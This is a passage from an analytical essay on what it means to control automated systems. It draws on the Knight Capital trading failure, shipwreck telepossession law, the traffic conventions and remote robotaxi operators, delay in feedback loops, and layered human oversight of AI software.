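The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and she had none when the message went out. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she was choosing precautions against leaks in general. That is a reasonable basis for expecting an explanation from her, but it doesn't show that she was in control of the leak. Anyone claiming that she was has to state how and by when she could have prevented it, and neither can be given for this leak.

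Luck also matters here. Two researchers could write the same agenda, and only one of them might receive the odd message that exposes its weakness. Baum and colleagues accept this. In their view, an agenda shifts the role of luck from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the agenda happens to cover the cases that come up. Both researchers are equally answerable in principle, though only the one who receives the message will have anything to explain.

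### Limits on a trading desk

Stockbrokers use control in advance because computers send orders faster than anyone can read them. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar market. These brokers must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set financial limit, looks like a duplicate, or has a suspicious price or size. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) places these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

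The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the phrase. The broker must be able to monitor the checks directly, and it alone must be able to adjust them in real time. It may use software from an exchange or another supplier independent of the customer, as long as it keeps that power. It must also keep its limits under review and be ready to show why it chose them. A person may check an order handled entirely by hand, but if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

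These limits have all three of Baum and Laux's marks. The broker sets them during trading for a particular customer or account, and can change them during the day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists as a failing that some firms let a trading venue set their financial limits unilaterally. The same limit set by the venue would block the same orders, but the firm responsible for it would no longer control it.

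On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its limits were not connected to its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault to 2003. Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, had a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left the code in place. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg without it.

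In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Seven years earlier, Knight had cut the feedback loop that would have stopped Power Peg, so it kept sending orders.

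In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. An SEC press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the commission's formal order gives it as the number of completed trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

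The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked that limit to the router. The router would have sent the same orders whatever the limit was, so in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it did not track the limit. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight knew how to build one, since some of its other trading strategies shut down automatically when they passed their limits.

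Without a working limit, Knight depended on monitoring and intervention, and both went badly. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled Power Peg function, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Its main monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

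Nobody at Knight had foreseen this chain of events. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the flood of orders whatever its cause, so nobody needed to predict it. It would only have had to stop the orders, since the goal was just to avoid a large loss. Finance is a favourable case because a computer can add up the money lost. The researcher has no such number for how well the agent respects her students.

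EU rules on algorithmic trading also require a "kill function" that lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. The firm has to build this in advance, but it works only if somebody recognises the emergency and activates the function. It can't undo completed trades. Knight's staff were still looking for the source of the problem while the trades went through.

Knight also illustrates what Baum and colleagues call the illusion of control, in which agendas, inspection records and revisions look like oversight but do not change what the system does. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its safeguards and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, after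 eight senior employees had signed their own. Even after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of test data left in a live system, Knight had made only narrow repairs to that system.

Baum and colleagues claim only that their approach makes the illusion easier to identify, not that it prevents this. The idea of tracking suggests one practical check. If Knight had lowered the $2 million limit on a test system and watched whether the orders stopped, it would have learned more than it could from any of the certificates.

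### What programmers control

The SEC fined Knight $12 million as a company but did not penalise the people who had written or installed its software. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo considers whether individual programmers could be criminally responsible when a self-driving car kills someone or an autonomous weapon attacks civilians. Bo notes that blame tends to fall on users. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, and the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges.

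The main difficulty is causation. Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In nearly every crash of a self-driving car, the programmers' work meets that test, because the car would not have been driving itself without the software. The test alone would therefore make far too many people responsible, so Bo adds two requirements. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job.

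A programmer who designs a faulty method for recognising objects could meet both. If somebody else mislabelled the training images, the programmer arguably couldn't have foreseen the car's mistakes. Bo places dashboard design outside the programmer's job, even if a bad design leaves the safety driver inattentive. For hacking, the answer depends on whether the programmer should have expected the attack and guarded against it. A pedestrian who unforeseeably slips into the road breaks the causal link.

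The required state of mind also differs between negligent homicide and war crimes. A programmer who should have noticed a serious risk may be guilty of negligent homicide after a fatal crash, but negligence isn't enough for a war crime, and lawyers dispute whether even knowingly taking the risk is enough under the Rome Statute. Bo doesn't want prosecutors to rely too heavily on these crimes. *In or out of control*, the Asser Institute's summary of her research, reports her concern that too much criminalisation could obstruct technology that might save lives. She thinks civil claims, product liability or the responsibility of states and companies may often fit better.

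Bo holds that a programmer's control begins with the programming and continues into use, when its effects appear. Baum and Laux would call much of this design rather than control. A programmer who finishes a car's code and moves to another company can no longer inspect what the car does or revise the code. The two accounts agree more closely about a programmer who adjusts a weapon's targets before or during an operation. Bo thinks this kind of involvement may be more common with weapons than with cars.

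Bo wants to find somebody who can fairly answer for a death, so it makes sense for her to ask what the programmer could foresee. She assumes that programmers don't yet owe a duty of care over every problem with the data, because they don't know enough about how learning systems fail. As they learn more, they will be able to foresee more of the risks. If her test is used as a definition of control, they will then, oddly, control more of those risks while having no more power to stop the car.

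## Control exercised from a distance

A programmer who has changed jobs can no longer affect the car. The people who recovered gold from the SS *Central America* were also far from the machine they used, but they directed it while it worked. A US court had to decide whether this gave them control of a shipwreck about 8,000 feet below them.

### A wreck without divers

The *Central America* sank in a hurricane on 12 September 1857, about 160 miles off South Carolina, carrying more than $1.2 million in commercial gold at 1857 prices. In the 1980s several teams wanted to salvage the ship, including the Columbus-America Discovery Group. The Fourth Circuit's *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company* (1992) describes the group's search and lawsuits in detail. The group needed a court to find that it possessed the wreck, because a salvor in possession can keep rivals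 away while it works.

Salvors usually took possession by sending divers, who brought up property over time or, if it was safe, lifted the whole wreck. Columbus-America instead sent a robot with cameras and mechanical arms. In 1989 the court accepted "telepossession" on four conditions. The salvor had to have located the wreck, receive live images of it, have a robot nearby that could manipulate objects there, and intend to exercise control. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) includes the dispute in a survey of half a century of robot cases, and Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) quotes Calo's account of the ruling.

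These conditions cover much of what a claim of control must specify. The live images supply the information and the robot's arms are the means. None of the conditions concerns how far away the people are. According to Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016), the same standard later helped establish salvage rights to the *Titanic*.

Columbus-America had already had trouble with the first condition. In July 1987 the court ordered rivals out of an area where the group thought it had found the ship. The group worked there for two years, recovering some artefacts and many lumps of coal, before it realised that this was a different wreck. The *Central America* lay about thirty miles away, and a new order protected that site from August 1989. During those two years the group had working equipment and a court order, but it had no control over the ship it wanted because it was wrong about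 where the ship was.

The group's power over the wreck came partly from its robot and partly from the court order. The robot could pick up anything from a small coin to an anchor weighing thousands of pounds, but it couldn't stop another team from lowering its own robot. The group needed the order for that. Marine Link explains that US courts order others to stay away from a salvor's site whether or not the salvor is there.

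Possession did not settle who owned the gold. The trial court later awarded all of it to Columbus-America, but in 1992 the appeals court reversed that award for reasons unrelated to the robot. It found too little evidence that the insurers who had paid for the lost gold had given up their claims, and it held that some other claimants had not had enough time to gather evidence.

A salvor can also visit a wreck in person without controlling it. Gregg Bemis owned the hull of the *Lusitania*, the liner that a German submarine sank off Ireland in 1915, and he wanted the contents too. In 1993 he went down in a submarine and used its gripper to pick up a spoon from the wreckage. In *Bemis v. RMS Lusitania* (1995), the trial judge, Clarke, let him keep the spoon but refused him the contents still on the seabed, because he had not shown "a high degree of control" over them. The Fourth Circuit upheld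 this in *Bemis v. Lusitania* (1996). Bemis had joined three expeditions in thirteen years, including one mainly to take photographs and another that ended after two days without recovering anything.

The comparison isn't exact, because Bemis claimed to own the contents, and ownership requires more than a right to salvage does. But he was also denied the exclusive right to salvage, partly because his work was not continuous. Bemis controlled only one spoon even though he had been to the bottom himself, while a team that stayed on the surface controlled a whole site.

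A robot that directs itself would be a harder case. Nextgov reports that a robot following a search pattern of its own design might not qualify, because the 1989 court stressed that a human operator directly controlled the robot's movements. That seems too strict if the robot acts on its own only while searching. The test should be whether people can see what the robot sees once it reaches the wreck and can tell it what to do there. If the robot also chose which objects to lift, and nobody could overrule it, the salvor's claim would be much weaker. Robohub also reports Calo's question about physical risk, which is greater for a crew on the high seas than for people who run an autonomous robot from land. That may be a good reason to pay the crew more, but it doesn't affect how well they control the wreck.

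### "Able to control"

The salvage court could write its own test, but governments that wanted to allow driverless cars had to work with an existing rule. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". The Vienna Convention of 1968 has nearly the same wording. In 2020, 52 countries belonged only to the Geneva Convention, 34 only to the Vienna Convention and 47 to both. The United States belongs only to the Geneva Convention and Germany only to the Vienna Convention. Neither convention specifies where the driver has to be.

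Smith (2014), in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, concluded that a computer could probably steer, brake and accelerate a car lawfully without a human's real-time input. The Geneva rule was one of the stronger objections, because a US treaty ranks as federal law and no state can waive it. Smith gives two replies in a blog post of the same title. The first is that operators of the research cars of the time could control them, since they could start them, stop them and intervene at any point. The second is that even a car with nobody at the wheel would probably comply if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human. In Smith's view, such a car would essentially be under control, whether its legal driver was a person, a computer or a company.

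The first reply is stronger than the second. A person who can intervene at any point is able to control the car, as the rule requires. The second reply substitutes the car's good behaviour for the driver's ability to control it, but a car can behave perfectly for years while nobody is able to correct it. The convention would also have little reason to mention a driver if good behaviour were enough.

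Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, argues that a self-driving car has no driver under the traffic conventions. The conventions expect a driver to hold a licence and be physically and mentally fit, so the driver must be a human, which excludes the manufacturer and the software. Vellinga takes the meaning of "driver" from national laws, especially Dutch and German law, and concludes that a driver decides direction and speed by operating at least some of the controls, with immediate effect. A user who sends the car to an address chooses its destination but doesn't decide when it turns, swerves or brakes, so the user isn't a driver either.

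A person's physical position matters much less in this account than in drink-driving law. Dutch courts have treated a person as the driver of a car while that person walked beside it, with the engine running, and steered through the open window. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is the driver at that moment. By the same reasoning, a person who steers a car over a radio link from another city could be its driver, while its owner in the back seat is not.

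Smith and Vellinga rely on different parts of the same rule. The Vienna Convention defines a driver as a person who drives, so a person must do something to become a driver. But a driver only has to be *able* to control the vehicle, and Vellinga accepts that the driver may not have to use that ability all the time. The two could agree about a test car with an employee at the wheel, but they disagree about an empty robotaxi. Under Smith's second reply, the car would be under control. Vellinga would say it has no driver, so there is nobody whose ability to control it could be assessed. Her view also has an odd consequence, which she partly accepts. A passenger who pulls an emergency brake is arguably the driver for that moment, so the car would have a driver only while somebody was stopping it.

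### How the conventions changed

Governments disagreed along similar lines. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith, 2020) describes the positions at the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both conventions. Some countries held that a driver must be a human who can steer, brake and accelerate. Others thought choosing a destination or ordering the car to stop was enough. A third view was that the driver rules do not apply to automated driving, because their drafters never contemplated it.

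The Forum had already settled a smaller version of this dispute. In 2014 it adopted an amendment to the Vienna Convention to cover systems that help a driver steer or brake. Under the amendment, which took effect in 2016, such a system is compatible with the driver's duty to be able to control the car if it meets international technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The override is therefore only one of two ways to comply, though the amendment is often described as an override rule.

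In 2020 the Forum used the same technique for cars without a human driver. The result is Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention, in force since July 2022. Under the article, the requirement to have a driver counts as satisfied while the car is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles operate. This applies only in the country whose rules the car meets.

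As Smith explains, the drafters left the meaning of "driver" open on purpose. Countries could regard the article as changing the law or confirming it, depending on whether they already thought automated driving was lawful. The compromise worked, but it makes Article 34 bis weak evidence about control, because a government can treat a car as if it had a driver without establishing that anyone, in the car or elsewhere, can control it. Any requirement that somebody be able to stop the car remotely has to come from national law or technical rules.

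The Geneva Convention has no such article. An amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they have never adopted an amendment. American robotaxis therefore operate under the 1949 wording, and their legality under the treaty depends on an interpretation like Smith's. Countries that belong to both conventions risk having to argue that the same car needs a special rule to count as having a driver under one convention but not under the other.

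The UN's vehicle standards forum writes its technical rules, which are separate from the conventions. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a person in the driver's seat remains ready to take over. In 2026 the forum was working on a much broader regulation that would also cover vehicles with no driver on board. The draft would require a manufacturer to make a documented case that its system is safe and to keep monitoring it on the road. Experts at the Global Forum have been drafting a new legal instrument on automated vehicles in traffic, an idea that Smith reported in 2020 as a way around the old conventions.

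### Driving a car and advising it

The engineering standard J3016 describes the remote worker's job more exactly than the conventions do, based on who performs the dynamic driving task. This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or scheduling a trip.

In J3016, remote driving means performing some or all of this task in real time without sitting at the car's steering wheel and pedals. There is no minimum distance, so the remote driver may be in another city, within sight of the car, or even inside it with a handheld controller. Remote assistance means giving a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, while the car still performs the whole driving task itself.

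Smith's slides, *Automation*, include a test case for the distinction. A driverless car reaches the site of a crash and stops in its lane. Someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path around the obstruction, and the car follows it using its own sensors. Smith asks whether there is a remote driver. Under the 2021 edition of J3016 there is not, because a person who supplies a new path is assisting, and the car still steers, brakes and watches for pedestrians.

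This answer is consistent, but it can understate what the assistant does. A path from the assistant determines where the car goes, much as an instruction to turn left does, and if the path crosses a pavement, the software has to detect that and reject it. The distinction between driving and assisting shows who performs which task but not how much the outcome depends on each of them, as Waymo's dispute with Senator Markey's office illustrated.

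Most of the remote work that robotaxi companies have disclosed is clearly either assistance or remote driving. The Waymo agent in Michigan who answered the question about the school bus was assisting. A Tesla employee who takes over a stranded car is driving remotely. Waymo's unused tool for making a stranded car creep forward is harder to classify, because a person would decide when the car moves but the software might still steer and look for obstacles. Waymo's staffing works out to about one agent for every 43 cars, which would be far too few if the agents were drivers. Whether it is enough for assistants depends on how often the cars send requests for help.

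Smith would prefer fewer legal categories. He warns in his slides that "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible", and he proposes treating the company behind an automated car as its driver. Similarly, under a US model law, an "automated driving provider" is the legal driver from the start of automated operation until a human deliberately ends it. Treating the company as the driver would clarify whom to fine or sue after the Austin incident, but it would not improve the company's ability to stop a car that is about to pass a school bus.

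### A supervisor in Germany and an operator in the UK

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle's automated driving during a trip and to approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

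If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it stops in a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must also check manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would put people at risk. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for these manoeuvres and has a switch for the trip as a whole.

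So if a German supervisor could not tell from the pictures whether a school bus had its signals on, they would have to refuse a manoeuvre that depended on the answer. But the car in Austin asked a factual question instead of proposing a manoeuvre. If a German car asked the same question because its software was unsure what it saw, the rule on approving manoeuvres might not apply, even though a wrong answer would be just as dangerous.

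Germany regulates remote driving separately from the supervision of driverless vehicles. An ordinance in force since December 2025 allows remote driving for a five-year trial period, and the remote driver has a driver's duties. The same control centre could employ one person to supervise driverless vehicles and another to drive cars remotely, with different legal duties.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns most duties to companies. It defines "control" narrowly, as control of the vehicle's motion. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. If a company had an employee watch every car on a screen, ready to take over the driving, its cars would not be travelling autonomously under the Act, even if the employee never intervened.

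A company called the authorised self-driving entity must ensure that each authorised vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Some vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in position to take control but is not driving. The Act gives this person broad protection from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. For trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government has planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

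| Role | What the person or company must be able to do | From where |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver, J3016 | Perform some or all of the driving in real time | Anywhere except at the car's own controls |
| Remote assistant, J3016 | Give information or advice while the car drives | Outside the car |
| Technical supervisor, Germany | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate automated driving | Normally a control centre |
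| User-in-charge, UK | Take over the driving | In the car, within reach of the controls |
| Licensed operator, UK | Detect problems during a trip and respond to them | Wherever it can meet its licence conditions |

Only the user-in-charge must be in the vehicle, because that person may have to start driving it. The German supervisor can stop a trip from a control centre but does not have to be able to steer. German law defines what an individual must be able to do more exactly than UK law, which is more exact about which company is responsible for the result. A UK operator that puts too few people on a shift breaches its own duty. The German owner must also make sure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks, but the law leaves the decision to approve a manoeuvre to an individual, who bears some of the blame for approving the wrong one.

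### What can go wrong over a distance

Distance probably contributed to the Waymo agent's wrong answer, but it did not cause the agent's inability to stop the car. An agent standing on the kerb in Austin with a tablet would have seen the stop arms and flashing lights, and would probably have answered correctly. But that agent could still only have answered the car's question. If the car had passed the bus without asking, the agent would have had no more power to stop it than one in Michigan. Better pictures could have fixed the first problem without moving anybody, and a stop button could have fixed the second.

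Distance did not rule out control in agency law or in the Bemba case either. Distance matters for machines because a person in the driver's seat sees, hears and feels the car directly, while a remote worker depends on cameras, a radio link and software permissions, any of which can fail. Pictures can also arrive too late to be useful.

Remote control can fail because the operator has the wrong information, even when everything else works. Columbus-America spent two years on the wrong wreck, although its robot carried out every command. A remote worker with a clear picture of the wrong part of the scene is in the same position, and may be more confident than one whose screen has gone blank.

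Authority over a vehicle can depend more on which country a remote operator is in than on how far away they are. Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, and their advice may be as good as advice from Michigan. But the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended in 2023 that the government ban remote driving from abroad, because police and courts would struggle to enforce British traffic law against drivers in another country. A driver in Calais would be much closer to London than one in Aberdeen but harder to prosecute. This is a reason to doubt whether the driver can be held to account, and has little to do with their ability to steer.

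If the connection fails, a remote person loses control, even if a contract or the law still gives them authority. German law therefore requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a safe state if its radio link is lost or hacked. The supervisor can't choose that stop, so the only human control over it is what engineers decided in advance. Their choice will sometimes be wrong, because stopping is safe in most places but not on a railway crossing. Pulling over can be dangerous too. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman after another car had knocked her into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

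## Control exercised with a delay

To keep the Cruise car from dragging the woman, somebody would have had to notice her under the car after its first stop, decide that it must not move, and get a command to it before it started to pull over. The intervention window is the time available for these steps, from the first detectable sign of a problem until nobody can prevent the effect any more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists time, usable evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome among the things a reviewer needs. Time is the easiest of these to check, because the check mostly involves adding up how long each step takes.

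### Seconds for a car, a night for a loan

A remote driver is steering a car at 50 km/h when a child steps into the road. Say the driver takes 0.5 seconds to notice the child on the screen and 0.7 seconds to decide to brake. Sending the video and the command over the network takes another 0.4 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car travels 25 metres in these 1.8 seconds, then needs about 14 metres more to stop on a dry road. If the child was 40 metres away, the car just stops in time. If the child was 30 metres away, the brakes had to take effect within about 1.2 seconds for the car to stop in time, so it hits the child at about 40 km/h even though the driver made no mistake.

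Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) describe similar delays in remote driving, where network delays can vary with location, congestion and weather, and reaction times differ between operators. A system that allows only enough time for average delays will therefore sometimes be too slow.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan at 4 p.m. and the bank sends the letter at 9 a.m. the next day, so the window is 17 hours long. An employee who starts work at 8 a.m. and needs ten minutes per case can stop a wrong refusal more than 16 hours after the software made it. But if 200 refusals are waiting, the employee can check only six before the letters go out, because time in a queue uses up the window just as network delay does.

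In both cases, it may be easier to give the person more time to intervene than to make them react faster. At 25 km/h, the remote driver would have had almost four seconds to start braking for the child 30 metres away. The bank could wait until noon to send its letters.

### How delay upsets a feedback loop

The window applies to a single intervention. If its readings arrive late, a controller that makes repeated corrections may also keep correcting an error that no longer exists.

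Picture an operator who keeps the water in a tank at a set level. Let *x* be the number of centimetres by which the level is above the target, and *u* the rate at which the operator changes it, in centimetres per minute. If nothing else adds or removes water,

$$x' = u$$

The operator corrects in proportion to the error, so *u* = −*Kx*, where *K* is the strength of the correction. If the readings are τ minutes old, the operator is responding to the level as it was τ minutes ago:

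$$x'(t) = -K\,x(t-\tau)$$

Say the level has been 10 cm too high for a while, *K* is 0.5 and the delay is 4 minutes. The operator starts draining 5 cm a minute. After two minutes the level is right, but the gauge still shows it 10 cm too high, so the operator keeps draining. By the time the reading begins to fall, the level is 10 cm too low, and it falls to 15 cm too low before it starts to rise. Each swing is larger than the last. If *K* is 0.25, the level sinks only 5 cm below the target and the swings die away.

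In the borderline case, the swings neither grow nor shrink. The level then follows a wave, *x* = cos ω*t*, and the equation becomes

$$-\omega \sin \omega t = -K\cos(\omega t-\omega\tau)$$

The two sides first match when the delay shifts the wave by a quarter of a cycle, so ωτ = π/2 and *K* = ω. The swings therefore die away only if

$$K\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

*K* must stay below 0.39 with a 4-minute delay and below 0.20 with an 8-minute delay. A longer delay therefore requires gentler correction, which leaves the tank at the wrong level for longer after every disturbance.

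The tank is a mild case, because its error stays the same if nobody does anything. Some errors grow. In certain chemical reactors, a mixture that is slightly too hot reacts faster and gets hotter still, while one that is slightly too cool reacts more slowly and keeps cooling. If *x* is now the temperature error and *a* is its growth rate,

$$x' = ax + u$$

and the operator again sets *u* in proportion to an old reading. *K* must be greater than *a*, or the error grows faster than the correction removes it. But the delay also limits how large *K* can be, and as the delay gets longer this upper limit falls towards *a*. At the upper limit, a steady swing requires *K* cos ωτ = *a* and *K* sin ωτ = ω. Dividing the second by the first gives

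$$\frac{\tan \omega\tau}{\omega\tau} = \frac{1}{a\tau}$$

The left side is greater than 1 for every angle between zero and a quarter of a cycle, so a solution exists only if *a*τ is below 1. If *a*τ is 1 or more, no strength of proportional correction works.

An error with growth rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a* minutes, so the longest workable delay is about 1.44 doubling times. If the error doubles every 10 minutes, the readings have to be less than about 14 minutes old. In practice they need to be fresher, because with a 13-minute delay *K* has to lie between *a* and about 1.17*a*, which leaves little room for misjudging either.

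### Letting a model stand in for new readings

These limits apply to an operator who treats an old reading as if it were current. The operator of the tank could have avoided the overshoot by keeping track of the draining. If the level was 10 cm too high four minutes ago, and the operator has drained 5 cm a minute for the last two minutes, it must be right by now. The estimate is the last reading plus the effect of everything the operator has done since:

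$$\hat{x}(t) = x(t-\tau) + \int_{t-\tau}^{t} u(s)\,ds$$

If this model of the tank is accurate, the estimate equals the true level, and the operator can correct as strongly as if there were no delay. A similar calculation removes the limit for the reactor.

A wrong model can produce a wrong estimate. If the tank has an unnoticed leak of 1 cm a minute, the estimate omits the last four minutes of leakage and is always 4 cm too high. The operator can discover this by comparing each estimate with the reading for the same moment, which arrives four minutes later. In the reactor, mistakes grow along with the error itself, so a reading that is wrong by half a degree leads to an estimate that is wrong by four degrees after three doubling times.

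A model can replace delayed readings of anything that can be predicted from past data. But even a perfect model of the car cannot predict that a child is about to step into the road, and the remote driver learns of such unexpected events only after the full delay.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan, who later developed the idea of supervisory control, and William Ferrell studied how people cope with delay when they operate a rudimentary mechanical arm, which could move in two directions and grasp. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how long a simple task took with a delay, and found that in some circumstances they could predict that time from measurements that didn't depend on the delay.

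*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) extended the work to more complex tasks. Without being told to, most operators made a move without feedback, stopped and waited to see the result, and then made the next move. This "move-and-wait" strategy made their completion times predictable, because each stop added roughly one delay. A job that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs six separate moves would take about 31 seconds with a 3.5-second delay, if the operator waits once after each move.

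Sheridan's student James Black tested whether this held for a more conventional arm that could move and turn in every direction. For his MIT thesis, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), he had three students stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and fit a plate over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. The arm responded at once, but the students watched it on a television screen that showed the picture 3.5 seconds late. Black created the delay by running a single tape through two video recorders, so that the second played back what the first had recorded. He also played white noise into the students' headphones so that they couldn't hear the arm.

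In 360 trials, half of them with the delay, all three students moved the arm and then waited for the picture, although nobody had suggested this strategy. Tasks took much longer with the delay, and completion times rose in proportion to the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The delay mattered most in the final, precise part of each task, where the students made many small moves. Waiting was also hard because the controls followed the student's hand, so even breathing could move the arm out of position. Three students are a small group, but the same strategy had appeared in the early experiments with a different arm.

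Moving and waiting solves the problem of the tank, since the operator never corrects the same error twice. But it works only if the situation doesn't change much during the wait, so it suits moving a wooden block but not driving near a child in the road. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, reports that when the delay was longer than about 1.5 seconds, people following a path began to move and pause, which kept them accurate but made them slower. When they had to keep a pace that left no time for pauses, accuracy got much worse beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people couldn't finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

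Engineers have tried to reduce the time operators spend waiting. Paul, Lindsay and colleagues (1993) connected the operator's controls to a computer simulation of the remote site, so that the operator could work without waiting for real pictures. They intended this for use in space and in the deep sea, where underwater signals may have to travel as sound. An acoustic link to the wreck of the *Central America* would have had a round-trip delay of about three seconds. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviewed thirty years of such work and described two main remedies, a display that predicts what the remote arm will do and supervisory control, which leaves part of the job to automation at the remote end.

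### Driving on Mars

Mars rovers depend on both remedies. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a driver on Earth who saw a rock ahead would be too late to steer around it. The team usually sends commands once per Martian day. It studies the pictures and measurements from the day before, plans a route on a computer model of the terrain, and tests the commands before sending them. The rover then drives for hours, and no one on Earth can correct it in time. It can use its own cameras to find a way around rocks, and it stops if it tilts or slips more than the team has allowed.

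The rover's software controls each turn of the wheels, while people on Earth control where the rover goes from one day to the next. They set its limits in advance and correct its course about once a day. This is enough because the ground hardly changes overnight and a stopped rover is normally safe.

The Opportunity rover shows what happens when the model is wrong. On 26 April 2005 it sank into a soft ripple of sand about 40 metres into a planned 90-metre drive. The rover measured its progress by the turning of its wheels, so it recorded the remaining 50 metres as driven although it had barely moved. The engineers learned of the problem only afterwards and needed more than five weeks to free it. On later drives they had the rover use its cameras to check more often that it was moving.

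The engineers could not have prevented Opportunity from getting stuck that day, but they still controlled the mission because they found out what had happened, had a working rover, and changed how it drove. Daily correction would not have helped if the rover had gone over a cliff.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

Baum and Laux distinguish control during a decision from review afterwards. A bank employee who checks refusals before the letters go out is controlling those decisions, even though the check takes all night. Baum and Laux call this arrangement "synchronous with latency". Another employee, who reads the previous week's refusals every Monday, can adjust the software or have the developer retrain it, but this affects only later applicants. Only the first employee can be a necessary cause of the answer that a particular applicant receives.

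The line is harder to apply when a decision takes effect in stages. An applicant may receive the refusal on Tuesday and have until Friday to show the seller of a house that the money is available. If the Monday reviewer's colleague spots the mistake on Wednesday and the bank reverses it at once, the bank has acted too late to stop the refusal letter but in time to prevent the loss of the house, which matters more to the applicant. A claim of control therefore has to specify which effect somebody could prevent, because the deadline for acting depends on the effect.

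Whether a correction comes after operation also depends on whose operation is meant. Baum and Laux distinguish the organisation that uses an AI system from the one that supplies it. The bank reviews its refusals between batches, when it isn't using the software, but the supplier is still responsible for a product in service, so a correction made then comes during the supplier's operation.

### Three layers of oversight

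In a hospital, a person who reads individual scans and a person who studies a year of results may both oversee the same software. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide such oversight into at least three layers. Their main example is a program that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Layer | What the overseer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Corrects or stops single outputs before they cause harm | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report |
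| Systemic | Looks for patterns and changes the software or the way people use it | A designer notices that accuracy is declining and retrains the program |
| Compliance | Enforces laws and contracts | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining |

Each layer works as a feedback loop in which the overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. They can also pass a problem to another layer. For example, a radiologist who keeps finding the same error can correct each report but can't retrain the program, so someone in the systemic layer has to do that.

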